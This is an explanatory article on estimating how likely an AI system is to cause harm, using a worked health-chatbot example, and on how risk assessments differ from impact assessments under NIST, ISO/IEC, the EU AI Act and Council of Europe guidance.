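# Estimating how likely an AI system is to cause harm, and how this differs from assessing its impact

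## What an estimate of likelihood says

A risk assessment of an artificial intelligence (AI) system identifies the harmful outcomes the system could cause and estimates how likely and how bad each would be. Such assessments have long been used in nuclear power, civil aviation and the transport of hazardous materials, as Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter (2022) note in *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems*. The practice is newer in AI, where it is now partly a legal duty. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate the systemic risks their models may pose. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) examines how far this requirement should extend. An impact assessment is broader than a risk assessment because it covers a system's good effects as well as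 its bad ones.

The *Singapore Consensus*, a research agenda that grew out of a conference with participants from 11 countries, describes the main goal of risk assessment as understanding both the severity and the likelihood of a potential harm (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025).

### Harm, hazard and risk

When the Society for Risk Analysis was new, it set up a committee to define "risk". Kaplan (1997) recalled in *The Words of Risk Analysis* that the committee gave up after four years and that its final report advised authors to choose their own definitions and explain them.

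Harm is damage to people, property, rights, society or the environment. A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a dangerous capability or a tendency to give wrong answers. Likelihood is how probable or frequent a specified harmful event is over a specified amount of use or time. Severity is how bad the harm is if the event happens. Risk combines likelihood and severity.

Kaplan and Garrick (1981) distinguish hazard from risk in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* using the example of the ocean, which is a hazard to anyone who wants to cross it. The risk is great in a rowboat but small aboard the liner *Queen Elizabeth*, because the ship is a safeguard against the hazard. Similarly, an AI model that can give out lethal doses is as hazardous on an isolated test machine as in a phone app with millions of users, but only the app puts many people at risk. Murray, Barrett and colleagues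 (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, criticise the leading AI companies' safety frameworks for setting limits on what a model can do, because a capability is only the source of a risk.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines risk as a "composite measure" of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, which can be good or bad. The definition appears in the chapter *Framing Risk* of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary framework for organisations that build or use AI. When the consequences are bad, risk depends on how much harm the event would do and how likely it is. NIST counts harm to individuals, groups, communities, organisations, society, the environment and the planet.

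In August 2026, NIST's website still carried the 2023 text of the framework, with a notice that a new version was in progress. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House had told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Removing them would not change the definition of risk.

An older formulation is more useful to someone who has to produce a number. For Kaplan and Garrick, a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each thing that can happen is a scenario, *s*, with a likelihood, *p*, and a consequence, *x*. The risk is the whole list of these triplets:

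R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

No list of scenarios is complete, so Kaplan and Garrick add an entry for all the scenarios nobody has thought of. They treat the fact that none of these has happened yet as evidence about how likely they are. Kaplan later advised analysts to write down what happens when everything goes to plan, and then work out how events could depart from that plan.

### A chatbot with 2 million conversations a month

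An invented example shows how the units work. A health-advice chatbot holds 2 million conversations a month, and the expected number of injuries to people who took a dangerous dose it recommended is 0.4 a month. An assessor would build that figure from the chain of events that leads from a user's question to an injury.

The figure of 0.4 injuries a month is an average, so one would expect four injuries over ten such months. Dividing 0.4 by the 2 million conversations gives a likelihood of 0.0000002 per conversation, or 1 in 5 million.

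The chance of at least one injury in a month is one minus the chance of none. If each conversation has a likelihood *p* of leading to an injury, independently of the others, the chance that *n* conversations lead to none is (1 − p)ⁿ. For rare events this is almost exactly e^(−np), where e is about 2.718 and *np* is the expected number of injuries. With 0.4 expected injuries in a month, the chance of none is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so the chance of at least one is 33%. A year brings 24 million conversations and 4.8 expected injuries, so the chance of none is e^(−4.8), which is under 1%, and the chance of at least one is 99%.

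| Amount of use | Conversations | Expected injuries | Chance of at least one injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 1 | 0.0000002 | 1 in 5 million |
| One day | about 67,000 | 0.013 | 1.3% |
| One month | 2 million | 0.4 | 33% |
| One year | 24 million | 4.8 | 99% |

Every row describes the same chatbot with the same fault. Its maker could truthfully advertise that 99.99998% of conversations lead to no such injury, and a critic could truthfully say that the product is almost certain to injure somebody within a year. The top row is most useful to a user deciding whether to ask one question, and the bottom row to a regulator or an insurer. Even the top row is an average, since a conversation about jet lag carries almost none of this risk and one about a child's fever medicine carries much more.

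Aviation has the same problem of scale. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours. Murray and colleagues restate this as one per 114,155 aircraft years, where an aircraft year is 8,760 hours in the air. If failures occurred at exactly this low limit, a fleet that logged 50 million flight hours a year would still expect one every 20 years.

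The conversions for the chatbot assume that injuries happen independently and at a steady rate. A faulty update that gave the same wrong dose to thousands of people in one afternoon would break that assumption. Injuries would come in clusters, with more months without injuries between them, but the average could still be 0.4.

It therefore matters whether one treats the average as the risk itself, as many people do. The page *Definition of Risk*, in an engineering textbook from Delft University of Technology, gives probability multiplied by consequences as an often-used definition. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for estimating AI risk continually, defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm. Kaplan and Garrick found the multiplication misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent mishap, and they preferred to say that risk is probability *and* consequence. A second chatbot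 with a hidden defect that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each month of injuring 400 people at once would also average 0.4 injuries a month. It would have about a 99% chance of getting through a year without hurting anyone, while the first chatbot has less than a 1% chance. An operator who saw only the averages would have no reason to prepare differently for the two chatbots.

The expected value is still a useful summary, and reporting the spread beside it addresses this objection. Murray and colleagues also multiply the frequency of attempts, the probability that a sequence of events runs to its end, and the size of the resulting harm. But they repeat the calculation many times with inputs drawn from a range, so they can give the chance that a year's damage exceeds a stated sum.

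### The event, the exposure, the period and the comparison

"The likelihood of harm is 1 in 5 million" could mean almost anything until its author has fixed four things.

An estimate of likelihood is an estimate for a particular event. "The chatbot recommends a dangerous dose" and "a person suffers an injury from a dangerous dose that the chatbot recommended" are different events, and the first is more common because some users will notice the error or never take the medicine. A tester can quickly count bad recommendations, but a report that labels that count "harm" overstates the likelihood of injury, perhaps by a great deal.

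The exposure is the amount of use over which the harm could occur. Developers may count it in conversations, users, miles or hours, and the unit they choose determines which row of the table the reader sees. The period is the calendar time the estimate covers, which does not determine the exposure by itself. If the chatbot's traffic doubled to 4 million conversations a month, the likelihood per conversation would stay at 1 in 5 million, but the expected number of injuries would rise to 0.8 a month and the chance of at least one in a month would rise to 55%. A forecast of harm for next year therefore depends partly on how much people will use the product.

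The figure of 0.4 injuries a month includes every injury that follows from the chatbot's bad advice. Without the chatbot, the same people would have searched the web, asked a relative or guessed, and some would still have taken a wrong dose. Marginal risk is the risk that an AI system adds compared with the situation without it. If those other sources would have led to 0.3 injuries a month among the same people, the chatbot's marginal risk is 0.1 injuries a month. If they would have led to 0.6, it is −0.2, and withdrawing the chatbot would increase injuries.

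Marginal risk can be negative in practice. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes a worked example comparing two ways of evaluating tenders (bids for a contract), either by two people or by a person and an AI system. The correct decisions were unknown, so the comparison used consistency as a proxy. Over 200 synthetic cases, the rate of inconsistent decisions was 0.2% lower with the AI system, which the paper describes as no worse and slightly better. "No worse" is the safer conclusion, because the difference is less than one case in 200 if it is in percentage points, and consistent decisions can still be wrong.

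The baseline is often the hardest number to get. NIST says that systems meant to augment or replace human work need some human baseline for comparison, and adds that this is difficult to systematise because AI systems perform tasks differently from people. Where the worry is that an AI system will help someone do deliberate harm, specialists call the added ability "uplift". In November 2026 NIST opened a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for public comment until 22 February. The "SI" stands for "superintelligence", which a White House order of September 2026 told federal agencies to write in place of "artificial intelligence", as Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?*

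With all four fixed, we expect 4.8 injuries over the next year from dangerous doses that the chatbot recommends, at 2 million conversations a month and before subtracting any injuries that would have happened without it. This statement is clumsy, but a year's records could prove it wrong. Murray and colleagues make the same case for using numbers in general, because a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to falsify than one that it will rise tenfold.

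### Frequency and degree of belief

AI risk work uses the word "probability" in two senses, sometimes in the same sentence. It can mean a frequency, which is how often something happens in repeated trials, or a degree of belief, which is how confident someone is, given the evidence, that a statement is true. Statisticians have argued for about two centuries over which meaning is the real one. Kaplan and Garrick held that both sides were right and were talking about different things.

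They connected the two meanings of probability, frequency and confidence, with the example of a lottery basket. The basket holds well-mixed coupons numbered 1 to 1,000, and you are about to draw one blindfolded. Your confidence that the number will be 632 or less is defined as 0.632. Anyone who gives a horse a probability of 0.632 of winning tomorrow is claiming the same confidence, although the race will happen only once. The frequency calibrates the scale, and people can then use the scale for events that have no frequency.

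Estimating AI risk requires both frequencies and degrees of belief. People have millions of conversations with chatbots, so a likelihood of "1 in 5 million" per conversation can be a frequency that someone could in principle count. But a 2% chance that a terrorist group will use a particular model in a new kind of attack within five years can only be a degree of belief, because those five years will happen only once.

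Kaplan and Garrick partly accept the objection that belief is too subjective to use in an assessment. They agree that risk depends on what the observer knows. In their example, a man in Los Angeles would have said that reaching into his mailbox was perfectly safe, while anyone who knew there was a rattlesnake inside would have disagreed. But they argue that a probability need not depend on the observer's temperament, citing the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who held that two ideal reasoners with exactly the same information must arrive at the same probability. Kaplan later preferred the name "evidence-based" probability. Real assessors are not ideal reasoners and seldom share all their information, so the argument supports only the weaker conclusion that a degree of belief is worth as much as the evidence behind it, which makes an estimate hard to use when that evidence isn't reported.

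### Chance variation and lack of knowledge

Even if the chatbot's average rate were known to be exactly 0.4 injuries a month, the monthly count would still vary. About 67% of months would have no injuries, 27% would have one and 6% would have two or more. The yearly total would be between two and eight about 90% of the time. Risk analysts call this chance variation aleatory uncertainty, and studying the chatbot more closely will not reduce it.

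In practice nobody knows the rate exactly. This second uncertainty is epistemic, meaning it comes from a lack of knowledge, and more evidence does reduce it. Kaplan recommends expressing it as a "probability of frequency", in which the rate is a frequency that exists in the world and a probability curve over its possible values shows what the assessor knows about it. The curve is broad when there is little evidence and narrows as more comes in.

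Uncertainty about the rate of harm can change the estimated chance of any harm, even when the expected number of injuries is the same. Suppose two assessors both expect 0.4 injuries a month, or 4.8 a year. The first has excellent data and is sure of the rate. The second thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.7. The first puts the chance of at least one injury in the year at 99%. The second puts it at 85%, the average of a 70% chance if the rate is 0.1 and near certainty if it is 0.7. The first would learn nothing from a study that could tell 0.1 from 0.7, but it would be worth paying for to the second, because a rate of 0.7 would mean more than eight injuries a year.

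A single figure such as "0.4 a month" or "99%" does not show any of this. Kaplan and Garrick wanted analysts to report their confidence in a rate as well as the rate itself, for example by saying they were 90% confident that the true frequency was no higher than a given value.

### Early and late estimates

How much an assessor can know depends on when they make the assessment. Before the chatbot exists, its designers have records from comparable services, their own reasoning about how an injury might happen, and the judgement of experts. Once they have a working model, they can ask it about doses and count the dangerous answers, although they have to guess what the public will ask. After release, they have real conversations and may also have reports of injuries.

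NIST warns that risk measurements taken early may differ from later ones, since some risks are latent at first and grow as systems adapt, and that laboratory results may differ from what happens in real use. Mougan and colleagues, several of whom work at the European AI Office, say that estimates of probability and severity, and assessors' confidence in them, may change in the same way. For a model with no earlier risk estimate, they suggest choosing evaluations using rough indicators such as the training data, the development techniques and the number of potential users. These indicators help assessors decide where to look, but the number of users, for instance, is relevant to exposure and doesn't show how often the model errs.

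Evidence from after release is more direct, but there may be little of it. If the true rate is 0.4 injuries a month, the chatbot has a 67% chance of causing none in its first month on the market, so a month without injuries would not prove that it is safe. Over a full year, we would expect to see about five injuries if all of them were discovered. But by then the developer may well have replaced the model, and the count would describe the old one.

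## How a risk assessment differs from an impact assessment

The estimate of 4.8 injuries a year covers only one effect of the health-advice chatbot. The chatbot also answers people who could not have reached a doctor, takes calls away from nurses, collects intimate questions and gets its users into the habit of asking a machine first. Someone deciding whether a health service should offer it would want to know about these effects too, and most of them can't be measured as a rate of injuries.

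The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023), a survey of assessment methods by a British research institute, defines an impact assessment as an evaluation of how a system will affect people or society, for better or worse. It calls risk assessments "very similar", except that they look specifically at the likelihood of harmful outcomes. The institute also found that the field has no common vocabulary or single standard process. Writers sometimes use "risk", "impact" and "harm" interchangeably when they name their methods, it found, so a document's title is poor evidence of what they did.

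### Five differences

A risk assessor starts with a stated harm and estimates how likely and how severe it is, whereas an impact assessor starts with the system and examines what it will change, and for whom. A risk assessor can therefore estimate only harms that someone has already identified, while an impact assessor may find effects that nobody had thought of as hazards.

Risk assessments and impact assessments also count different effects. According to *Impact Assessments for Artificial Intelligence*, an explainer that the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, wrote before NIST finished its 2023 framework, risk assessment has a "negative slant" that assumes AI is inherently risky and looks for threats and vulnerabilities, while impact assessment has a more positive slant and weighs benefits alongside risks. This describes fairly well how the two kinds of document read, but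 an assessor who estimates 0.4 injuries a month need not assume anything about AI in general, and the estimate may be reassuringly low. The explainer also applies its distinction inconsistently, since it calls an impact assessment "a risk management tool" and sums up its purpose in the question "for whom could it fail?", which is about harm.

A risk assessment deals with events that either happen or don't, and so can be counted, whereas an impact assessment deals with changes in people's lives, such as patients seeing their doctor less often. These changes vary in size and may build up over years, and the people affected may disagree about whether they are good.

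In principle, an impact assessment needs a wider group of people than a risk assessment. Estimating an injury rate takes engineers, statisticians and, for this chatbot, pharmacists. Finding out what the chatbot changes also takes patients and nurses, because they know things that never appear in the conversation logs. In practice, the participants vary. Among the methods that the Ada Lovelace Institute surveyed, project teams in the Canadian government score their own systems, Microsoft's internal teams fill in the company's impact assessment template, and technology companies usually hire outside consultants to assess effects on human rights. In a process designed for access to the British health service's medical images, a panel of patients, doctors and nurses helps set priorities. All four are called impact assessments or something similar, so involving the people affected is a common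 aim of the method but not part of its definition.

The two kinds of assessment also produce different results. A risk assessment gives a rate, a probability or a rating for each harm. When Google commissioned the consultancy BSR to assess the impact of a tool that recognises celebrities in pictures, BSR produced a list of human rights at risk, including privacy, freedom of expression and the rights of children, along with recommended actions. For example, it recommended limiting the database to people who had voluntarily sought public media attention. Acting on that advice doesn't require knowing how often people would misuse the tool. But BSR did the assessment once, before launch, on hypothetical uses, and the Ada Lovelace Institute noted that BSR did not go on to study how customers used the product.

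| | Risk assessment | Impact assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How likely and how severe is a stated harm? | What will the system change, and for whom? |
| Effects counted | Harms | Benefits and harms |
| Unit | An event, such as an injury from a recommended dose | A change, such as patients seeing a doctor less often |
| Who takes part | Mostly people who can estimate rates | Also the people whom the system affects |
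| Result | A rate, probability or rating for each harm | An account of the effects and a plan for dealing with them |

### The chatbot assessed both ways

The risk assessment of the chatbot gives an expected rate of 0.4 injuries a month from dangerous doses. A fuller assessment would include other harms, such as a missed warning sign of a stroke, each with its own rate and severity.

The impact assessment has no obvious starting point, but it could begin with access to advice. Suppose that one conversation in 20, or 100,000 a month, comes from a person who would otherwise have had no advice. The value of these conversations depends on whether the advice was right and whether the person could follow it. Someone who lives four hours from the nearest specialist, for example, gains little from being told to see one.

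Clinicians' work changes too. If one conversation in 50 replaces a ten-minute call to a nurse, the chatbot replaces 40,000 calls a month. That is about 6,700 hours, or the work of some 44 nurses at 150 hours each. A short-staffed health service might use those hours to shorten waiting times, while another might cut nursing jobs. Either way, the remaining calls would probably be harder on average, since a chatbot takes the easy questions first.

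Privacy belongs in both assessments. For the risk assessment, an assessor can estimate how likely a data breach is over a year. The impact assessment covers how people are affected by the company holding a record of their health worries, even if no breach occurs. Some users may ask less freely because of that record. Others will tell the chatbot things they would never tell their family doctor, and this may be the most useful thing it does for them.

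Reliance on the system is an effect that can itself raise the injury rate. Users may check a dose against the label on the packet at first, then stop after a year of good answers. If growing trust made people 50% more likely to take a recommended dose without checking it, the expected number of injuries would rise from 0.4 to 0.6 a month with no change to the model.

The impact assessor then has to ask who gains and who loses. Suppose that people writing in a second language have 10% of the conversations and suffer half of the injuries. Their risk of injury is 1 in 1 million per conversation, while everyone else's is 1 in 9 million. The overall rate of 1 in 5 million describes neither group. A risk assessor could calculate both groups' rates, but would do so only after someone had suggested that language might matter.

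These findings can't simply be added together. Economists can convert access, jobs and injuries into money or years of healthy life, but the conversion rates are value judgements, so somebody still has to judge the findings as a whole. A nurse who has lost a job, for example, may reject the rate that makes the total positive.

### The international standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) treat the two kinds of assessment in separate international standards. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risk. ISO/IEC 42005, *AI system impact assessment* (May 2025), gives guidance on assessing effects on individuals, groups and society. It covers benefits as well as harms, the parties a system directly affects, intended and unintended uses, and measures to address the effects. It also covers system failures and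 foreseeable misuse, which are standard subjects of risk assessment.

The two standards differ mainly in whose interests they consider. ISO/IEC 23894 builds on ISO's general standard for risk management, which defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and here the objectives are those of the organisation doing the assessment. Under that definition, a risk can be favourable. An injury to a user counts, but so does a resulting lawsuit, and a well-insured company might rate 0.4 injuries a month as a modest business risk. For this reason, the Ada Lovelace Institute considers "a risk to who?" one of the most important questions in any evaluation. ISO/IEC 42005 focuses the assessment on the people affected.

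The standards also connect the two assessments. According to the introduction to ISO/IEC 42005, an organisation can include what it learns about foreseeable impacts on people in its overall risk assessment, and an annex gives guidance on using the impact standard with ISO/IEC 23894. This is useful because many of a company's risks come from impacts on people. The danger is that the company's directors might hear about an effect on the public only to the extent that it threatens the company.

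### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act uses the usual definition of risk, the probability of harm combined with its severity, and sets two separate duties for high-risk systems. Article 9 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or market it under their own name, to identify and estimate foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to keep doing so throughout the system's life. Article 27 requires some deployers, the organisations that use such a system, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use it.

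The content of the rights assessment is close to that of a risk assessment. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) lists what the deployer must describe: the process in which it will use the system, the period and frequency of use, the people affected, the specific risks of harm to them, the human oversight, and what it will do if the risks materialise. The period and frequency of use help in estimating exposure. The list does not include benefits. Ferrigno and colleagues regard the clause on specific risks of harm as the crucial one.

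They also object that a deployer can satisfy that clause by working through scenarios of use and checking each for a breach of some legal obligation, which takes account of the effect on rights only indirectly. They want assessors to ask directly whether a scenario promotes or weakens a right, and to weigh rights against each other when they conflict. For example, the chatbot might comply with every rule on data and product safety, yet a health service could use it as grounds for closing rural clinics. This would make access to care less equal without anyone breaking the law.

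Neither duty applies yet in December 2026. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, in fields such as education or employment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product. The rights impact assessment concerns only the first group, so that duty starts in December 2027. The regulation gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. According to the timeline in the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies had by then published one of the standards the Act relies on, which covers quality management.

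If the chatbot counted as a medical device that needs an outside conformity check, its maker would face the risk management duty from August 2028. Data protection law already requires a European operator to do an impact assessment before processing personal data in a way that is likely to pose a high risk, and handling health data on a large scale is a standard example. The July amendment lets deployers refer to this assessment, or paste in parts of it, where it already meets a requirement of the rights assessment, and the European AI Office has to develop a template questionnaire, including through an automated tool. This spares small organisations some duplicated work, but it also makes it easier to complete the form without talking to anyone the system affects.

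### The Council of Europe's combined method

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, has gone furthest in combining the two assessments. Its *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) is voluntary guidance on assessing an AI system's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The four elements are an analysis of the system's context, engagement with the people affected, a "risk and impact assessment", and a plan to reduce the harms.

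The proposal behind it, *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021), kept the tasks more separate. A project team could complete the preliminary risk analysis as a form, and simple rules would then generate a report on the system's provisional risk level and what to do next. In the impact assessment that followed, the team and the people affected were to judge the severity of possible harms together, look for harms that the form had missed and design remedies. The adopted version combines risk and impact in one step. It also lets an organisation decide whether to carry out engagement, which Leslie and colleagues had described as safeguarding the fairness and accuracy of the whole process.

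Most of the method concerns adverse effects, but it also covers benefits at two points. Assessors should record positive impacts as well as negative ones, because a system can distribute a benefit unfairly. Before the detailed work starts, they should also ask whether the benefits of building or deploying the system outweigh its risks. This includes comparing the system with a world without it, by asking whether existing technology would do the job better and how much risk the AI adds.

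The Council of Europe's guidance is less careful about likelihood. It ties a risk's level of probability to the kind, quantity and quality of information that the risk is likely to materialise. This confuses how probable a harm is with how much evidence there is about it. Read literally, the guidance would let a team record a low probability of dosing errors just because it had never looked for them. The guidance also uses "level of exposure" to mean the proportion of a group that suffers an impact, which is a result of using the system. An assessor who mistook that figure for the amount of use and multiplied it by an injury rate would get a meaningless number.

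### Ranking by severity first

Human rights practice is distinctive in deciding which harms to address first mainly by their severity, and only secondarily by their probability. Under the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, adopted in 2011, companies that cannot address every harm at once should start with those that are most severe or that delay would make impossible to remedy. Severity has three components, which the Council of Europe also adopts: scale (how serious the harm is), scope (how many people it reaches and over what time) and reversibility (how far anyone can restore the victims to their earlier position).

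If everyone has a right not to suffer a certain injury, a company can't excuse the injury by pointing out that it was rare or that other customers did well. In practice, the company also usually estimates the probability itself and has a reason to want a low figure. If the harm has never happened, almost any low figure is hard to refute. Severity is easier to judge in advance, since a doctor can describe what an overdose of a heart drug does without knowing how often the chatbot will recommend one.

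Suppose the chatbot's maker can fix one fault this year. It could correct the ordinary dosing errors, which cause 4.8 expected injuries a year, or close a security gap that might let an intruder alter the answers and injure 1,000 people at once. If the chance of such an attack is 1 in a million per year, the gap accounts for 0.001 expected injuries a year. A company that ranked faults strictly by severity would still fix the gap first, even though the dosing errors cause 4,800 times as many expected injuries. But if the chance is 1 in 100, the gap accounts for 10 expected injuries a year, and fixing it first is the right choice. Nobody has a record of such attacks on this product, so the company would have to base its decision on a probability it had more or less made up.

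The rule is therefore a good guide when probabilities are guesses, but a worse one as the estimates improve. If its users ignored probability entirely, the most lurid scenario would top every list, so they need at least a rough test of whether a harm is plausible. The part about delay is sounder than the rest, because a harm that will soon become irreversible is more urgent than an equally likely one that can be reversed.

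Probability can also enter an impact assessment through the measure of scope. For a single disaster, scope is the number of people in its path. For dosing errors, it might be one, since each error hurts one person, or 4.8 a year. The yearly figure already includes the likelihood and the amount of use, so an assessor who multiplies it by a probability counts the likelihood twice.

The Council of Europe cites the Guiding Principles for its concept of severity but does not follow their ranking. It recommends that a team that has to set priorities base its decisions on the relative probability and severity of the impacts, and it lets the team decide how to combine the two. It keeps the Guiding Principles' concern with delay, which it gives as an example of when priorities become necessary.

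### Where the labels cross

Australia's government has an "impact assessment tool" for its agencies' uses of AI. The guidance page *Inherent risk assessment* explains one step, in which officials rate the likelihood and consequence of each category of risk and read the combined rating off a matrix. If they are uncertain or disagree, they choose the higher rating, and the highest rating in any category becomes the rating for the whole use. This step is a risk assessment by the five differences above, although under the guidance, officials should also consider the expected benefits before going ahead with a use that has significant risks. Taking the highest rating is cautious, but it doesn't account for the number of risks, so a system with eight medium risks gets the same overall rating as a system with one.

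Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment has "impact" in its title, but the Bipartisan Policy Center calls its result a "risk score". Federal bodies must complete the assessment when they automate administrative decisions about people. The version that the Ada Lovelace Institute described in July 2023 had 48 questions about risk and 33 about mitigation. The Bipartisan Policy Center explains that the answers yield a "raw impact score" for the risks of automation and a "mitigation score" for how the department manages them, and that the final score determines how much oversight the project needs. This score is not a probability. It doesn't specify an event, exposure or period, so no later record of harm could show that a given score was wrong, and a project that scores 60 is not twice as likely to hurt someone as one that scores 30. The score may be good enough for sorting projects into levels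 of scrutiny, but an official who treated it as a forecast would be misusing it.

Work labelled "risk assessment" can be just as broad. The Singapore Consensus counts measuring and forecasting AI's effects on society as risk assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to produce yearly risk assessments that cover negative effects on public debate and elections, which can seldom be dated or counted.

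Some scholars want to deliberately include benefits in risk assessment. In *AI Risk Assessment*, Novelli, Casolari and colleagues worked from a 2023 draft of the AI Act and objected that its fixed categories treat a system's impact as settled in advance by its technology and field of use. They would build a scenario for the actual use, drawing on the way climate scientists combine hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response. Then they would weigh the values that the system helps and harms against the interference that the legal safeguards cause. A rule that stopped the chatbot from answering any question about doses would prevent the 0.4 injuries a month, but it would also deny correct answers to everyone who needed them. Novelli and colleagues are right that whoever chooses the safeguard has to compare those two effects. But the benefits don't change the injury rate, and the comparison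 is easier to check if that rate is a separate figure.

### Effects without a triggering event

ISO/IEC lists unwanted reductions in workforce among the concerns that AI raises. Labour market disruption doesn't happen on a single day. In the example, a nurse retires and her employer doesn't replace her, a training course closes for lack of applicants, and wages at a call centre lag behind prices. Each of these events has several causes, and in most cases the chatbot would be a minor one.

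An assessor can turn such an effect into an event by choosing a threshold. "Telephone nursing posts in the region fall by at least 20% within three years" will either happen or not, so a forecaster could give it a probability. This is useful because it makes a vague worry testable. But the threshold is arbitrary, since a fall of 19% would hurt nearly as many people but wouldn't count. The forecast also covers all causes together, so attributing any share of the fall to the chatbot would take a second estimate of what would have happened without it. The assessor could avoid the arbitrary threshold by forecasting a range for the number of posts in three years' time, but would still need the second estimate to separate the chatbot's effect from other causes.

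A harder problem arises when many systems each contribute a little. If 40 health chatbots each reduced the demand for telephone nurses by 1%, assessors could call the effect of each one negligible, even though together they would remove two-fifths of the work. The Council of Europe tells assessors to ask whether a system adds to wider harm when it runs alongside others with similar functions, and whether the effects accumulate on people in the future. But these questions come in the detailed risk and impact assessment, which a team may skip if its first screening finds the impacts insignificant or unlikely. A diffuse effect is very likely to look insignificant for any one product, so the team could screen it out before anyone asked about accumulation.

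Impact assessments are not automatically better here. One shortcoming the Bipartisan Policy Center lists is that they may concentrate on the short term because long-term outcomes are so uncertain. A company that makes one chatbot also has no access to the other 39 companies' figures and little influence over the total. A government department or professional body is better placed to assess effects on a whole labour market, and could then tell each developer what to report.

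### One process or two

There is a good case for combining the two assessments, because assessors already do much the same work in both. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that risk and impact assessments typically share five components: identifying risks, ranking them, planning how to reduce them, monitoring them and communicating the findings. The main differences it found were in how assessors carry out these steps, who takes part, how wide a range of impacts they consider and how accountable they are. The two assessments also need many of the same facts. Estimating marginal risk requires knowing what people would do if the chatbot did not exist, which is a question about its impact. Judging severity requires knowing who would be harmed, since a dose that makes one adult drowsy may stop a frail patient's breathing. Separate assessments would also add expense, and the Bipartisan Policy Center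 lists cost and time among the drawbacks of even a single assessment.

The best argument for keeping the two assessments separate is that a document that also lists benefits can obscure the injury rate. If the chatbot's marginal risk is −0.2 injuries a month, a combined report might give only that figure. But the people the chatbot injures are not necessarily the ones it spares, and the net figure gives the maker no reason to repair a fault that still injures somebody every two or three months. A team eager to launch can also easily add a benefit late in the process. If the report gives the injury rate separately, people can still check it against later records.

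The two arguments are compatible, because the first is about gathering facts and the second is about reporting them. One team can hold the workshops, study the users and collect the data for both assessments. It should then report the likelihood of each serious harm as a separate figure, before offsetting anything against it, alongside the wider account of who gains and loses.

### Choosing the assessment that a decision needs

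The type of assessment needed usually depends on the decision. A decision needs a risk assessment if the answer would change when a stated harm became more or less likely. Examples are whether to release an update, what to charge for insurance, and which of two safeguards to buy. A decision needs an impact assessment if reasonable people could agree on the rate of every harm and still disagree about what to do. For example, people could accept the same injury rate for the chatbot but disagree about whether a health service should replace its telephone line with it, because they value the nurses' jobs or the rural patients' access differently. Such a decision nearly always needs a risk assessment too, as one of its inputs.

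The risk assessor should give the impact assessor each rate with its event, exposure, period and uncertainty, and should break it down by group wherever the data allow. The impact assessor cannot weigh "low risk" against 100,000 conversations with people who had nowhere else to ask. In return, the impact assessor identifies harms missing from the list and groups more vulnerable than the average user, and provides the comparison with life without the chatbot.

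The impact assessor should also report changes in how people use the product, because these changes alter the likelihood of harm after the risk assessor has finished. If users have stopped checking doses against the packet, or if twice as many people now ask the chatbot about their children's medicines, last year's injury rate no longer applies.

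## Estimating before there is a system to test

Before the health-advice chatbot exists, its designers can estimate how often it would injure people by listing the sequence of events that would lead to an injury and judging how likely each event is. Risk analysts call such a sequence, from a hazard to a harm, a risk scenario.

The nuclear industry was the first to do this on a large scale. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its Reactor Safety Study, which broke a catastrophic reactor failure into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the study as the first large-scale use of fault tree and event tree diagrams. The paper grew out of a workshop where 22 experts discussed how far such methods can work for AI.

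### Backwards from the harm, forwards from the trigger

A fault tree starts with the harm and works backwards. For the chatbot to injure someone with a bad dose, three things must happen: it recommends a dangerous dose, the person takes it without checking, and the dose injures them. Analysts use an AND gate to join events that must all happen, and multiply their probabilities.

They then look for the causes of each event. The chatbot might recommend a dangerous dose because it recalls the wrong figure, confuses pounds with kilograms or overlooks another medicine that the user mentioned. Any one of these errors is enough, so an OR gate joins them. If their chances in a conversation about doses are 1 in 10,000, 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 20,000, the chance of at least one is almost exactly their sum, 1 in 5,000. Adding is accurate here only because the probabilities are small. If two independent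 faults each had a 50% chance, adding would give 100%, but the chance of at least one is 75%.

Designers can use the fault tree to choose what to fix. The confusion of units accounts for a quarter of the dangerous answers, so removing it would prevent about a quarter of the injuries if the three kinds of error are equally harmful.

An event tree starts with a trigger and works forwards, branching wherever events could go either way. Here the trigger is a conversation about a dose. One in 20 of the chatbot's 2 million monthly conversations is of this kind.

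| Step | Probability | Expected number a month |
|---|---|---|
| Someone asks about a dose | 1 in 20 conversations | 100,000 |
| The chatbot gives a dangerous answer | 1 in 5,000 of those | 20 |
| The person acts on it without checking | 1 in 10 of those | 2 |
| The dose causes an injury | 1 in 5 of those | 0.4 |

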